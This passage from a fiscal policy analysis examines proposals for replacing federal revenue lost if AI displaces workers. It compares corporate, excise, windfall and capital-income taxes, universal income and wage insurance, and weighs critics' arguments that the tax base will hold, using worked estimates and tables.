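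This would be difficult to put into tax law because the same server can run a better search program or replace a researcher, and the company gets the same deduction either way. Sytsma calls for research on how to tell the two uses apart at the level of a company or an industry. The study also measured income and inequality, not federal revenue, so it supports the aim of protecting workers' position more than any particular way of protecting the budget.

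### Higher corporate taxes

To replace wage taxes, Price and Suresh mainly propose collecting more from corporations. They say doubling the corporate tax rate would roughly match the tax on labor. This would mean raising the rate in section 11 of the tax code from 21 to 42 percent.

A higher corporate tax rate raises money only if companies have profits to tax. If all $452 billion of corporate tax in fiscal 2025 came from the 21 percent rate, companies had taxable profits of about $2.15 trillion, or 7.1 percent of GDP. In RAND's 10 percent case, monopoly pricing adds about 4.6 percent of GDP to those profits, while at-cost pricing could cut them by a tenth. The table shows the revenue from both rates in each case as a share of GDP, ignoring tax avoidance.

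| Case | Taxable profit | Tax at 21% | Tax at 42% | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 | 7.1% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 10% displaced, monopoly pricing | 11.7% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 10% displaced, at-cost pricing | 6.4% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| All labor displaced, monopoly pricing | 53% | 11% | 22% | 11% |
| All labor displaced, at-cost pricing | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |

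When AI has displaced a tenth of labor, doubling the rate raises about twice as much revenue under monopoly pricing as under at-cost pricing. At full displacement, it raises 11 percent of GDP under monopoly pricing and almost nothing under at-cost pricing.

Matching the tax rate on labor is also a different goal from replacing lost revenue. In the scenario with monopoly pricing and new jobs, revenue has already risen, so Congress doesn't need a higher rate. With monopoly pricing and no new jobs, covering a loss of 1.3 percent of GDP would take a rate of about 32 to 36 percent, depending on how much profit other businesses lost because displaced workers spent less. With at-cost pricing and no new jobs, it would take about 40 to 46 percent. All of the extra revenue would come from companies that earned nothing from AI, some of which would already be losing customers to it.

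Expensing, which lets a company deduct the full price of an investment at once, reduces the harm that a high corporate rate does to investment. If a company spends $100 million on servers and expenses them, a 42 percent rate cuts its tax bill by $42 million. The government has in effect paid 42 percent of the price and will collect 42 percent of the profit. An investment that just breaks even before tax still breaks even after tax, so the tax falls mainly on profits above the ordinary return, which is what an AI monopoly would earn.

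For the same reason, doubling the tax rate would do little to discourage employers from replacing workers. MIT Stone Center reports a 5 percent rate for software and equipment. That rate is so low largely because companies can deduct these investments quickly, and the deductions become more valuable when the tax rate rises. Congress would have to change the deductions to influence whether employers choose machines or people.

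Some companies would also stop being corporations. At a 42 percent corporate rate, a shareholder who paid the top rate on dividends would keep about 44 cents of each dollar of profit, while a partner in a firm that pays no corporate tax would keep at least 63 cents. Large public companies would find it hard to become partnerships, but a small AI company with a few rich owners could do it easily.

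### Intellectual property held abroad

Price and Suresh also want to end tax avoidance schemes in which companies move intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries. An AI company's most valuable property is its software and trained models, which it can move to another country by signing a contract. The US parent sells or licenses the rights to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. The subsidiary collects fees from customers or the parent and reports the profit there.

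US law limits the benefit of moving profits abroad by taxing the profits of foreign subsidiaries, though at a lower rate. Since the start of 2026, a company can deduct 40 percent of most such profits, which reduces the rate from 21 to 12.6 percent. On $100 million of profit, a company owes $21 million if it earns the money in the United States and $12.6 million if a subsidiary earns it in a country with no corporate tax, a saving of $8.4 million.

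If Congress doubled the corporate rate but kept the section 250 deduction for foreign profits, the tax would be $42 million at home and $25.2 million abroad, so moving the profit would save $16.8 million. Wenger also says on the podcast that a higher corporate rate gives companies a reason to move income and intellectual property offshore. Congress would therefore do well to change the deduction when it raises the rate. Repealing the deduction would be the simplest way to remove the incentive.

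Congress could also tighten the rules on the price a subsidiary pays for the rights. Section 482 lets the government adjust prices between related companies that differ from what unrelated companies would have agreed to. That test is hard to apply to a new AI model because there may be no comparable sale and nobody knows how much the model will earn. The earlier a company transfers the rights, the easier it is to defend a low price.

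This option helps under monopoly pricing, where owning the technology produces large profits, but less under at-cost pricing, where there is little profit to move. Its main weakness is that Congress has much less power over companies with a foreign parent. If the United States taxed worldwide profits more heavily than other countries did, new AI companies might set up their headquarters elsewhere.

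Experts disagree about how serious that risk is. In Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, Bastani, an economist at the Swedish research institute IFAU, says that taxing capital enough to make up for a large fall in labor's share of income would require global coordination, because capital would otherwise leave. Bastani doesn't expect countries to agree. Bogenschneider of Texas A&M University argues that coordination isn't necessary. An AI company can move a patent to Ireland but not its American customers, so a tax on its US sales is harder to escape than a tax on its profits.

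### Excise taxes

Price and Suresh recommend relying more on excise taxes, which are taxes on the sale of particular products, such as gasoline, cigarettes or airline tickets. The seller usually pays the tax and adds some or all of it to the price. They don't name any products in their summary. Congress could raise existing excise taxes or create a new one on AI.

An excise tax brings in money even if the seller makes no profit, as with at-cost pricing, or books its profit in another country. But if Congress sets the tax as a percentage of the price, low prices shrink the revenue here too. Suppose AI does work that used to cost employers 4.6 percent of GDP, and running it costs a tenth as much. At-cost sales would be about $140 billion a year, and a 10 percent excise would raise $14 billion, compared with at least $350 billion in lost labor taxes. Under monopoly pricing, the same tax would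 raise up to $140 billion, because the owner would charge almost as much as the workers used to cost.

A fixed charge per unit of use, such as a token tax, would be a more reliable source of revenue because it doesn't fall when the price does. Raising existing excise taxes would avoid the problem of defining AI, but they bring in too little to replace much of the lost revenue. Excise taxes, estate taxes, fees and the other small sources together raised only 0.6 percent of GDP in fiscal 2025, so doubling all of them would cover less than half of the lost labor taxes in the 10 percent case.

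An excise tax on AI could also raise demand for labor by making AI more expensive relative to workers. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors low taxes on investment, reports that some proposals cover only new AI tools such as language models, while others cover automation of any kind. It describes a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders that would combine excise taxes on automating technology with an end to full deductions for equipment. But a tax on every sale would also fall on uses of AI that replace nobody, such as reading hospital scans that no doctor would have had time to check. Businesses would pass some of the tax on to customers, including people who had lost their jobs.

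### Windfall profits

Price and Suresh say policymakers could consider regulation, special taxes or nationalization if a few companies made very large profits from replacing workers. Unlike a higher corporate tax rate, these measures could be limited to the companies that owned the AI, but they would make sense only if those companies charged monopoly prices.

A windfall profits tax applies to profits above a level Congress considers normal. Suppose an AI company has $200 billion invested and earns $80 billion a year. If Congress treated a 10 percent return as normal, $20 billion would be exempt, and a 50 percent tax on the other $60 billion would raise $30 billion. Ramzanali lists this tax and public ownership among taxes on AI companies and their products.

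The revenue from such a tax is hard to predict. Companies would have a reason to exaggerate how much they had invested or to move profits into parts of the business the tax didn't cover. The revenue would also disappear if competitors caught up and prices fell. The United States taxed oil companies' windfalls from 1980 to 1988, and the tax raised far less than Congress had expected because oil prices fell.

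Regulation could mean limiting the price of AI, as states do for electricity companies. Replacing monopoly pricing with a limit close to cost would benefit customers, but the government would lose corporate tax revenue worth about 1.0 percent of GDP in the new-jobs scenario and 0.3 percent in the other. Price and Suresh present regulation as a way to manage windfall profits and reduce disruption to the labor market. A price limit would curb those profits, but it could worsen the disruption because lower prices would lead more employers to replace workers with AI. Rules on where companies may use AI would be better suited to protecting jobs.

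Nationalization would give the government all of an AI company's profits, but the Constitution requires it to pay the owners a fair price. If a company earned $100 billion a year before tax and $79 billion after it, and investors valued it at 20 times its after-tax profit, the government would have to pay $1.58 trillion. Interest on that at 4.5 percent would be $71 billion a year. Since it already collects the other $21 billion in tax, the government would gain only $79 billion a year, or about $8 billion after interest. At 25 times after-tax profit, it would lose about $10 billion a year. So the government would profit only if it bought before investors recognized how much the company would earn, or if it ran the company at least as well as they expected.

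### Supporting spending when prices fall

If cheap AI causes deflation, Price and Suresh recommend using monetary or fiscal tools to keep total dollar spending from falling. This wouldn't require a change to any particular tax provision. The Federal Reserve could cut interest rates or buy bonds, and Congress could cut taxes, send people money or spend more itself.

Fiscal support would cost much more than the revenue it protected. A 5 percent fall in GDP, about $1.5 trillion a year, would reduce federal revenue by about $260 billion. If each dollar the government spent added one dollar to GDP, it would have to borrow $1.5 trillion to recover that $260 billion, leaving it about $1.25 trillion deeper in debt. Preventing a depression might justify the cost, but protecting revenue would not. Price and Suresh warn that policymakers should use these tools cautiously to avoid adding to the debt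 burden.

Monetary policy is much cheaper for the government, and lower interest rates would also reduce the cost of its debt. But the Federal Reserve can't cut rates much below zero, and it can't steer the money toward businesses that still employ people. Support for spending would therefore restore more revenue in the scenario with new jobs, where many businesses still employ people, than in the scenario without new jobs.

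### Universal income or insurance

Price and Suresh intend the universal income, or a similar transfer program, for the two scenarios without new jobs. Congress could use the tax code to send the money, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic. The payments that most Americans received then were legally advance refunds of a tax credit.

The main difficulty is the cost. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 270 million adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, or 10.7 percent of GDP. That equals 62 percent of federal revenue in fiscal 2025. Congress could recover part of the cost by taxing the payments back from people with high incomes. Paying the same amount only to the 17 million people displaced in RAND's 10 percent case would cost about $200 billion a year.

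The report says such a program would need "a robust funding source," and whether one exists depends largely on how AI is priced. Under monopoly pricing, companies would pay up to $290 billion more in corporate tax, enough to give each displaced worker about $17,000 a year. But the government couldn't also use that money to replace the labor taxes those workers used to pay. Under at-cost pricing, there would be no extra corporate tax, so Congress would have to borrow, cut other spending or tax the people who still had incomes. Each payment would buy more, though, because prices would be lower.

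A cheaper approach is to insure workers against losing their jobs. Robert Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, written for the Brookings Institution, sets out a costed version. The plan aims to protect workers from disruption caused by AI, whereas a universal income would also go to people whose jobs AI had not affected. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* discusses similar forms of targeted help: more generous unemployment insurance, worker training, and wage insurance, which pays people part of the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for people who lose their jobs because of foreign trade, already includes training and wage insurance, and Congress could open it to people displaced for other reasons.

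An example, separate from Litan's own costing, shows why wage insurance is cheaper than the universal income. Suppose AI displaces 1.1 million workers a year, which would add up to 10 percent of the labor force, or about 17 million people, over 15 years. Each finds a job that pays $30,000 less, and the insurance covers half the difference for two years. About 2.2 million people would receive payments at any time, at a cost of $33 billion a year, or about one percent of the cost of the universal income. If AI displaced all 17 million at once, the insurance would cost $255 billion a year for two years.

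Transition insurance is meant to be temporary, so it suits the two scenarios in which displaced workers find new jobs. It could help them accept lower-paid work sooner. In the two scenarios without new jobs, displaced workers would have no new wage to top up. Their unemployment benefits would run out, or Congress would keep extending them until they became a permanent income.

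## The view that the tax base will hold

RAND's options matter most if AI lowers workers' total earnings. Writers at ITIF, the Tax Foundation and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expect the tax base to survive AI much as it survived earlier technologies. They also think taxes designed for a collapse in wages would slow the growth that keeps revenue rising.

Those who expect the tax base to hold argue that employers replace people with AI because it does the work for less, so AI that displaced millions of workers would also make the economy more productive. Muresianu writes in the Tax Foundation article *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* that AI would have to contribute to productivity and growth before there was reason for concern about disruption. If incomes rise, tax revenue should rise too. Labor's share of net income (income after depreciation and taxes on production)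 has also stayed near 70 percent since 1940.

Workers also change jobs often. Bunn and Muresianu (2026), in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, count roughly 63 million hires and as many separations (quits, layoffs and retirements) in 2025. If AI displaced 10 percent of the labor force over 15 years, it would affect 1.1 million people a year and raise annual separations by less than 2 percent. Palagashvili told a Senate committee that about 95 percent of firms using AI had so far reported no change in total employment.

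Bunn and Muresianu suggest that some industries could move to a four-day week without cutting pay by a fifth. RAND's November estimate counts hours, but someone who works 32 hours a week instead of 40 for the same $60,000 pays the same tax. AI could therefore, in principle, remove 10 to 15 percent of working hours without reducing tax revenue.

In RAND's framework, this view depends on whether displaced workers find similar pay. Productivity can rise without output growing. If AI takes over the work of 10 percent of employees and they find no other work, the other 90 percent produce the same GDP as before. Output per worker rises by 11 percent, but labor taxes still fall. Even with 63 million hires, a lawyer who loses a $300,000 job may not find another at that salary.

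### ITIF's threshold

ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, published in May 2026, calculates that the labor share would have to drop from 57 percent to about 52 percent in a single year to push tax revenue below the previous year's level. Over the past 73 years, the share has fallen by an average of about 0.1 percentage point a year.

ITIF starts with 2023 GDP, about $27.7 trillion, and multiplies it by 17 percent, the average share of GDP that the government collects, to get revenue of $4.7 trillion. It then assumes that GDP grows at its 2004–2024 average, about 4.5 percent a year including inflation. With a stable labor share, revenue would grow by about $210 billion, to $4.9 trillion. ITIF taxes labor income at 17 percent, so each one-point drop in the labor share reduces revenue by 17 percent of one percent of GDP, or about $49 billion. Dividing $210 billion by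 $49 billion shows that a drop of 4.3 points would cancel the revenue growth. ITIF lowers the share one whole point at a time, so its answer is five points.

For any number of years *n*, the required fall in the labor share is

(*r* ÷ *t*) × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + *g*)ⁿ)

where *r* is revenue as a share of GDP, *t* is the tax rate on labor income and *g* is growth. Because *r* and *t* are both about 17 percent, they cancel, and the threshold depends almost entirely on growth. The formula gives a labor share of 48 percent in Year 2, a point above ITIF's figure, and 21 percent in Year 10, which matches it.

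ITIF assumes that the government collects no tax on income that moves from wages to profits, which makes its own conclusion harder to reach. If the government collected 11 percent of that income, roughly the share of profits that the corporate tax takes in the national accounts, it would lose 6 cents instead of 17 on each dollar of lost pay. The labor share would then have to fall by about 12 points in a year.

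A decline in labor share of 0.1 percentage point a year adds up to about 7 points over 73 years, the full width of the range that ITIF calls stable, which makes the comparison with history less reassuring. At ITIF's tax rate and fiscal 2026 GDP, 7 points of labor share account for about $380 billion a year in tax revenue.

### Last year's revenue is a low bar

Revenue can exceed last year's figure and still leave the government much worse off. With the labor share at 52 percent, federal revenue in ITIF's Year 1 would be about $250 billion lower than with a stable share. Muresianu concedes that CBO's baseline already includes productivity growth of 1.5 to 1.7 percent a year, so AI might only deliver the growth CBO expects.

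About half of the growth in ITIF's calculation is inflation. Real GDP grew by about 2.1 percent a year from 2004 to 2024, so a fall of about 2 points in the labor share would be enough to reduce what a year's revenue can buy.

If revenue stayed at its fiscal 2026 level of $5.40 trillion for ten years, the tax base would not have eroded by ITIF's test. But if spending grew with the economy over the same period, from $7.40 trillion to about $11.4 trillion, revenue would cover less than half of it, compared with 73 percent now. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, use a more demanding measure, the effect of each AI scenario on federal debt. They write in World Commerce Review that debt would rise considerably relative to GDP even with faster growth.

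RAND's November estimate and ITIF's threshold are compatible. If 10 to 15 percent of labor income disappeared, the labor share would fall by about 6 to 9 points. Over 15 years, the decline would average at most 0.6 points a year, far below the threshold. Revenue would rise every year, from $4.7 trillion to between $8.3 trillion and $8.5 trillion. But it would have reached about $9 trillion without the displacement, so the government would have a shortfall of $500 billion to $800 billion a year, assuming none of the lost income came back as new wages or taxable profit.

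ITIF also assumes the same growth whatever happens to wages. AI could make growth faster, which would raise the threshold. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn 2026) projects up to $216 billion of additional revenue by 2030 in a rapid-growth scenario, even though capital gets much of the new income. The paper's estimate supports ITIF's conclusion better than ITIF's own calculation does, because it compares revenue with a projection instead of with the year before. But if AI sold at cost lowered prices enough to stop GDP growing in dollars, the threshold would be zero, so any fall in the labor share would reduce revenue.

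### Losses among high earners

ITIF applies a 17 percent tax rate to every dollar of labor income. Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, gives 17 percent as the Treasury's estimate of the average federal rate on labor, but puts the top rate on an additional dollar at 40.8 percent. RAND expects the heaviest losses among well-paid people, whose pay is taxed at far more than 17 percent.

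The table repeats the Year 1 calculation for the three salaries used earlier. The last two columns show how many jobs at each salary would have to disappear in one year, without being replaced, to cancel the $210 billion of revenue growth. The first of these columns counts no tax on the employers' savings, as in ITIF's calculation. The second assumes that employers pay 21 percent corporate tax on those savings.

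| Salary of lost jobs | Federal tax as share of job's cost | Fall in labor share needed | Jobs lost, savings untaxed | Jobs lost, savings taxed at 21% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 22% | 3.3 points | 14.8 million | 330 million |
| $300,000 | 32% | 2.3 points | 2.1 million | 6.1 million |
| $1,000,000 | 37% | 2.0 points | 0.6 million | 1.3 million |

For ordinary salaries, ITIF's conclusion holds by a wide margin as long as the savings become taxable profit. The 330 million jobs in the first row are nearly twice the US labor force. Even at $300,000, the 6.1 million jobs probably exceed the number of Americans who earn that much.

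The conclusion is weaker if AI is cheap. Under at-cost pricing, the savings go to customers and the employers owe no extra tax. Losing 2.1 million jobs like the lawyer's, about 1.2 percent of the labor force, would then be enough to stop revenue from growing for a year. ITIF's calculation uses only the total paid to workers, so it would leave out both the pay level of the lost jobs and the price of AI.

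### Reforms for any scenario

The Tax Foundation still recommends reform. Muresianu argues that nobody knows what AI will do to the economy, so Congress should choose reforms that would be worth making in any case.

One concerns unemployment insurance. Employers pay a higher tax rate if they have laid off more people, a system called experience rating. It discourages firing, but Muresianu argues that it also makes employers reluctant to hire, particularly people changing careers, and encourages employers to use contractors. Reducing it could help workers displaced by AI find jobs. In RAND's scenarios with monopoly pricing, revenue differs by 2.3 percent of GDP depending on whether displaced workers find jobs. But experience rating also makes employers bear part of the cost of layoffs, so weakening it would make replacing people with AI cheaper.

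Muresianu would also raise the cap on what a company can deduct for training its workers, and pay for this partly by ending ineffective tax credits. A company can deduct the full price of a server at once, so the cap on training favors buying servers over retraining employees. Raising it fits well with RAND's aim of preserving incentives to employ people.

The largest proposal is a value-added tax that would reduce the deficit and replace part of the income tax. It would tax people's spending, whether the money came from wages or dividends. Price and Suresh's framework suggests that revenue from this tax would also fall if displaced workers found no new jobs, because most households pay for their spending out of wages.

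Bunn and Muresianu apply the same principle to help for workers. Few eligible people use Trade Adjustment Assistance, mainly, they argue, because it is hard to show that trade caused a particular layoff. A fund for people displaced by AI would have the same problem, since many companies that announced AI layoffs were in financial trouble or had overhired in 2021 and 2022. Bunn and Muresianu would improve ordinary unemployment insurance instead. RAND's universal income would also avoid the question of what caused a layoff, though at a far higher cost.

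### From tariffs to broader taxes

Bunn and Muresianu also argue that a special tax on AI would reverse a historical trend toward broader tax bases. Early in the Industrial Revolution, the federal government relied on tariffs and excise taxes because collecting money at ports and distilleries was easier than collecting it from every person and business. Technological change then made it possible to tax broader bases such as income. They argue that existing taxes will apply to much of the gain from AI as companies earn profits and investors sell their shares.

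The argument is a fair objection to RAND's recommendation to raise more revenue from excise taxes, which have a narrower base than the income tax. Price and Suresh's proposal to stop companies from moving intellectual property abroad, however, would broaden the corporate tax base.

The history is a mixed guide to the future. The payroll tax, which employers first paid in 1937, now supplies a third of federal revenue, even though it covers only wages and is therefore narrower than the income tax. The income tax became a mass tax during the Second World War, when the number of taxpayers rose from about 4 million to more than 40 million and Congress made employers withhold the tax from wages. Technology made that possible, but Congress acted because it needed money for the war. Withholding also works best when most income arrives as a paycheck, and in RAND's scenarios it may no longer arrive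 that way.

Existing taxes may also raise less from the gain than Bunn and Muresianu expect, because many shareholders will put off selling, some until they die. Bunn and Muresianu note that Loudoun County, Virginia, lowered residents' taxes in 2025 partly because its data centers paid so much property tax. That revenue goes to the county rather than the federal government.

### New tools and higher pay

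Michel, of the Cato Institute, argues in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* (2026) that capital's gains need not come at labor's expense. For example, spreadsheets automated manual tabulation and freed accountants to do better-paid analysis. In Michel's view, a tool that makes workers more productive also makes them more valuable to employers, who then bid up wages. Taxing the tool would slow investment in it and hold wages down.

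Michel cites a review suggesting that 1 percent more capital per worker raises wages by about 3 percent, which looks much too high. In the standard textbook model, with capital receiving 31 percent of income, as in Michel's own figures, the same increase raises wages by about 0.3 percent. The direction of the effect supports Michel's case, but its size probably doesn't.

The spreadsheet argument works when a person still has to do part of the job. If software halves the time an audit takes and competition halves the price, accountants as a group work more hours only if clients buy more than twice as many audits. If AI does the whole audit, accountants have no task left for it to make more valuable. In RAND's new-jobs scenarios, people move to other work and revenue holds up or rises. So Price and Suresh could accept the spreadsheet story as one possible outcome but deny that it is the only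 one.

Michel also makes a stronger point, that tax revenue from workers' pay can grow even if labor's share of income falls. Suppose AI makes the economy 20 percent larger, from 100 to 120, while the labor share falls from 57 to 50 percent. Workers' total pay rises from 57 to 60, or about 5 percent, and the tax on it rises too unless pay shifts toward people in lower brackets.

### Where RAND and its critics agree

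Like RAND, some of these critics want the government to depend less on taxing wages. The Tax Foundation would replace part of the income tax with a value-added tax. Michel would cut income and payroll taxes along with government spending, and tax AI fortunes when their owners spend them. Of the three think tanks, only ITIF argues for leaving the tax base alone. It warns that higher taxes on capital would discourage investment and research, on which US semiconductor companies spend 17.7 percent of their revenue.

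These critics also do not expect AI alone to fix the budget. Bunn and Muresianu write that deficits are high "as far as the eye can see." Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, estimates that even an optimistic AI scenario would bring in only $1 trillion a year in new net revenue by 2036, about half of the fiscal 2026 deficit. It adds that wage tax revenue may lag if capital owners receive most of the gains.

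The main practical disagreement is about when to act. Price and Suresh want Congress to prepare before the losses appear, while the critics object to designing taxes around an extreme outcome that may never come. If displacement takes 15 years, the shortfall would grow by only about $20 billion to $30 billion a year at ITIF's tax rate and fiscal 2026 revenue, so a two-year delay would leave Congress with a gap of $40 billion to $60 billion to close. If the same losses came within a year or two, the gap would be $300 billion to $460 billion before Congress had passed anything.

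## The view that income from capital should be taxed more

In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, an August 2026 article for the Tax Policy Center, a joint venture of the Urban Institute and the Brookings Institution, Gordon and Patel expect AI's gains to go disproportionately to people who own capital. They would tax capital income more, whether it came from AI, oil or apartment buildings. The case for doing so doesn't depend on mass unemployment, which they consider less certain than the danger from the federal debt. Congress wouldn't have to define AI, and the tax would still raise money if AI mattered less than people expect.

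Wamhoff and colleagues at ITEP describe similar reforms but don't recommend a single approach. In *AI Disruption Plan*, a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, Horwitz and Moller (2026) would spend the money on training, unemployment insurance and wage insurance. They expect AI to disrupt work without permanently reducing it. OpenAI has also called on governments to tax capital owners' returns from AI, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*.

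### What the lighter tax costs

Gordon and Patel rely on projections by Dynan and colleagues, who estimated federal debt 30 years ahead in four AI scenarios. CBO expects debt to rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. In the scenario hardest on workers, AI raises annual productivity growth by 1 percentage point, unemployment ends up 2 points higher, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the top fifth of the income distribution. Debt then reaches 126 percent of GDP. If the extra income were taxed at the average rate for households in that top fifth, 25.9 percent, debt would be 81 percent instead.

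The 45 percent of GDP gap in debt assumes that capital income is taxed at 15 percent. To calculate that rate, Dynan and colleagues started with investments that earn just enough to be worth making. CBO's tax rates on these are about 6 percent for equipment and 21 percent for structures, which they averaged to 10 percent. Income from existing assets and unusually high profits is taxed at 28 percent, because the company pays 21 percent and the shareholder pays an assumed 9 percent of what remains. They gave each kind of income equal weight, which makes 19 percent, and subtracted 4 percentage points for evasion. Without the adjustment for evasion, the gap would be closer to 28 percent of GDP.

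Gordon and Patel write that debt falls most when income shifts from labor to capital, but the comparison is misleading because that scenario also has twice as much extra productivity growth as the others. In a scenario with half the extra growth, where well-paid workers share the gains with owners, debt falls by the same 49 percent of GDP. The low tax on capital therefore cancels the budget benefit of doubling the extra growth. This is better evidence for their proposal than the comparison they chose.

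### Is capital undertaxed?

Michel argues that the tax code treats labor and capital about equally. At the top rates, the tax on a dollar of profit paid out as dividends is about 40 cents (21 from the company and 19 from the shareholder), and the tax on an extra dollar of pay is 40.8 cents.

Those are statutory rates, which apply to taxable income. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) distinguishes them from average and marginal effective tax rates. The average effective rate is the tax paid in a year as a percentage of income. The marginal effective rate is the share of a planned investment's return that taxes will take over the investment's life, adjusted for when the payments fall due. Published figures vary widely, partly because they are based on different measures.

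| Measure | Labor | Capital | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top statutory rate | 40.8% | about 40% | Michel |
| Average effective rate | 17% | mid-20s to mid-30s | Michel |
| Effective rate estimated by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo | about 25% | about 5%, equipment and software | Michel |
| Marginal effective rate on new investment, from CBO | – | 6% equipment, 21% structures | Dynan and colleagues |
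| Rate assumed for extra income from AI | 25.9%, all income of the top fifth | 15% | Dynan and colleagues |

The marginal effective rate matters when a company is deciding whether to buy one more server. According to CRS, this rate is lowest on intangible assets, which include software, and next lowest on equipment. AI consists largely of these two kinds of assets. Michel replies that the low rates mostly reflect expensing. He also argues that workers bear the employer's payroll tax through lower pay, so the tax doesn't push employers toward machines. Michel may be right about employers' decisions, but the government still loses the payroll tax when a machine replaces a worker.

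The tax on large profits matters more for revenue. Michel expects existing taxes to capture those profits, and companies do owe 21 percent. The 19 cents from the shareholder is the weaker part, because tax on a gain is due only when the shares are sold. If an investor buys shares that rise 8 percent a year, sells them after 30 years and pays 23.8 percent of the gain, the return after tax is about 7.1 percent a year. A tax of only 11 percent on each year's gains would leave the same return.

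Many shareholders owe no tax in any case. Rosenthal and Burke (2020), of the Tax Policy Center, estimated that taxable accounts hold only about a quarter of US corporate stock. Retirement accounts, foreign investors and nonprofits own most of the rest. Savers pay income tax on withdrawals from traditional retirement accounts, but they deducted their contributions, so the return itself largely escapes tax.

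In the example of the $300,000 lawyer, the government collected $100,612 on the salary. It would collect $81,160 if the firm paid out its savings and only a quarter went to shareholders who owe the top rate. The true figure would be somewhat higher if the payout took the form of dividends, because foreign investors usually pay some US tax on dividends, though rarely on gains from selling shares.

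Michel's average rates make labor look lightly taxed because the 17 percent figure covers all workers, including many who owe little income tax. Dynan and colleagues assume a 28 percent tax rate on unusually high profits. At that rate, an AI system's profit is taxed more heavily than a $60,000 job (22 percent of the job's cost) but less heavily than a $300,000 job (32 percent). If RAND is right that AI will mostly displace highly paid people, capital is undertaxed for budget purposes because AI profit would be taxed at a lower rate than the pay it replaces.

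The gap is widest for the very rich. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate by Boll, Saez and Zucman that California's billionaires paid 0.2 percent of their wealth a year in individual income tax from 2023 through 2025. If that wealth grew by 7 percent a year, they paid about 3 percent of the gain, not counting the tax their companies paid. Dynan and colleagues also cite Liscow, who calculates that existing taxes apply to about 60 percent of the economic income of the top 0.1 percent, including gains on assets they haven't sold. The figures differ partly because Liscow measures how much income the government taxes at all, rather than how much tax people pay, and partly because most billionaires hold more of their wealth in unsold stock than other very rich people do.

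### What the reforms would raise

Most of the available revenue estimates come from CBO's (2024) volume of options for reducing the deficit. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for lower deficits, collected them in *CBO's Revenue Savings Options*. The estimates predate the 2025 tax law, so some would be different now. The deficit projections in CRFB's *CBO Releases February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) imply that GDP will average about $38 trillion a year over the period, and the shares of GDP in the last column are based on that figure.

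| Reform | Revenue, 2026–2035 | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the corporate rate from 21 to 28 percent | $980 billion | 0.26% |
| Tax foreign profits at the full corporate rate | $345 billion | 0.09% |
| Extend the 3.8 percent investment surtax to exempt business profits | $440 billion | 0.12% |
| Raise rates on long-term gains and dividends by 2 points | $110 billion | 0.03% |
| Tax gains and dividends much like wages | about $400 billion | 0.11% |
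| Make heirs keep the original purchase price for tax purposes | $230 billion | 0.06% |
| Tax gains when the owner dies | $570 billion | 0.15% |

The corporate figure is seven times CBO's estimate of $140 billion per percentage point. The estimate for taxing gains and dividends like wages, roughly $40 billion a year, comes from Horwitz and Moller.

In RAND's two scenarios without new jobs, the government loses the equivalent of 1.3 and 1.6 percent of GDP, or about $4.9 trillion and $6.1 trillion over the same decade. Combining the higher corporate rate, the foreign profits reform, the wider surtax, wage-like rates on investment income and a tax on gains at death would raise about $2.7 trillion, roughly half of either loss. This total is approximate because each reform affects how much the others would raise.

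CBO's estimate implies that each percentage point added to the corporate tax rate would raise $14 billion a year, well below the $21.5 billion that comes from dividing corporate tax receipts by the current rate. The yield is lower because companies report less profit when the rate rises, and because some receipts don't come from the 21 percent rate. In RAND's scenario with monopoly pricing and no new jobs, taxable profits rise by between a fifth and two-thirds. Covering the lost revenue in that scenario would take a corporate rate of about 42 to 50 percent at CBO's yield per point, rather than 32 to 36 percent.

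Unless profits surge, corporate income is too small to replace wages as a tax base. CBO (2026) projects that wages and salaries will stay at about 42 percent of GDP, while domestic corporate profits fall from 11.3 percent in 2025 to 10 percent in the early 2030s. A tax on profits would therefore need about four times the rate of a tax on wages to raise the same amount.

**Gains and dividends.** According to CRS's *A Comparison of Two Open-Source Tax Microsimulation Models*, Congress's tax analysts count the lower rates on long-term gains and dividends as a tax expenditure, revenue the government gives up through a special provision. Horwitz and Moller would tax this income in brackets similar to those for wages, but with a separate standard deduction of $31,500 for a married couple. A couple with $10,000 of investment income would owe nothing on it, while a couple with $1 million would owe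 tax on $968,500.

The reform raises only about 0.1 percent of GDP partly because investors choose when to sell. Some hold their assets longer when the rate rises, and gains on assets held until death are exempt from the tax. Researchers at the Penn Wharton Budget Model estimated in 2021 that raising the top rate on gains to 39.6 percent would lose $33 billion over ten years. If Congress also ended the exemption at death, the same increase would raise $113 billion.

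**Gains at death.** Suppose a founder dies with shares that cost $1 million and are now worth $101 million. Under current law, the heirs can sell them immediately and owe no income tax, because a rule called stepped-up basis treats $101 million as their purchase price. With carryover basis, the heirs would keep the founder's price of $1 million and owe up to $23.8 million when they sold. If the government taxed the gain at death, the estate would owe that sum at once. CBO estimates that taxing gains at death would raise more than twice as much as carryover basis, because heirs who keep the original price can still put off selling. Either reform would apply in addition to the estate tax, which large estates already owe.

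**Unsold gains and wealth.** Wamhoff and colleagues explain that Senator Ron Wyden's Billionaires Income Tax Act would tax gains on traded shares every year, whether or not the owner sold them. Owners of assets that are hard to value, such as private companies, would pay when they sell, with an extra charge that removes the benefit of delaying the tax.

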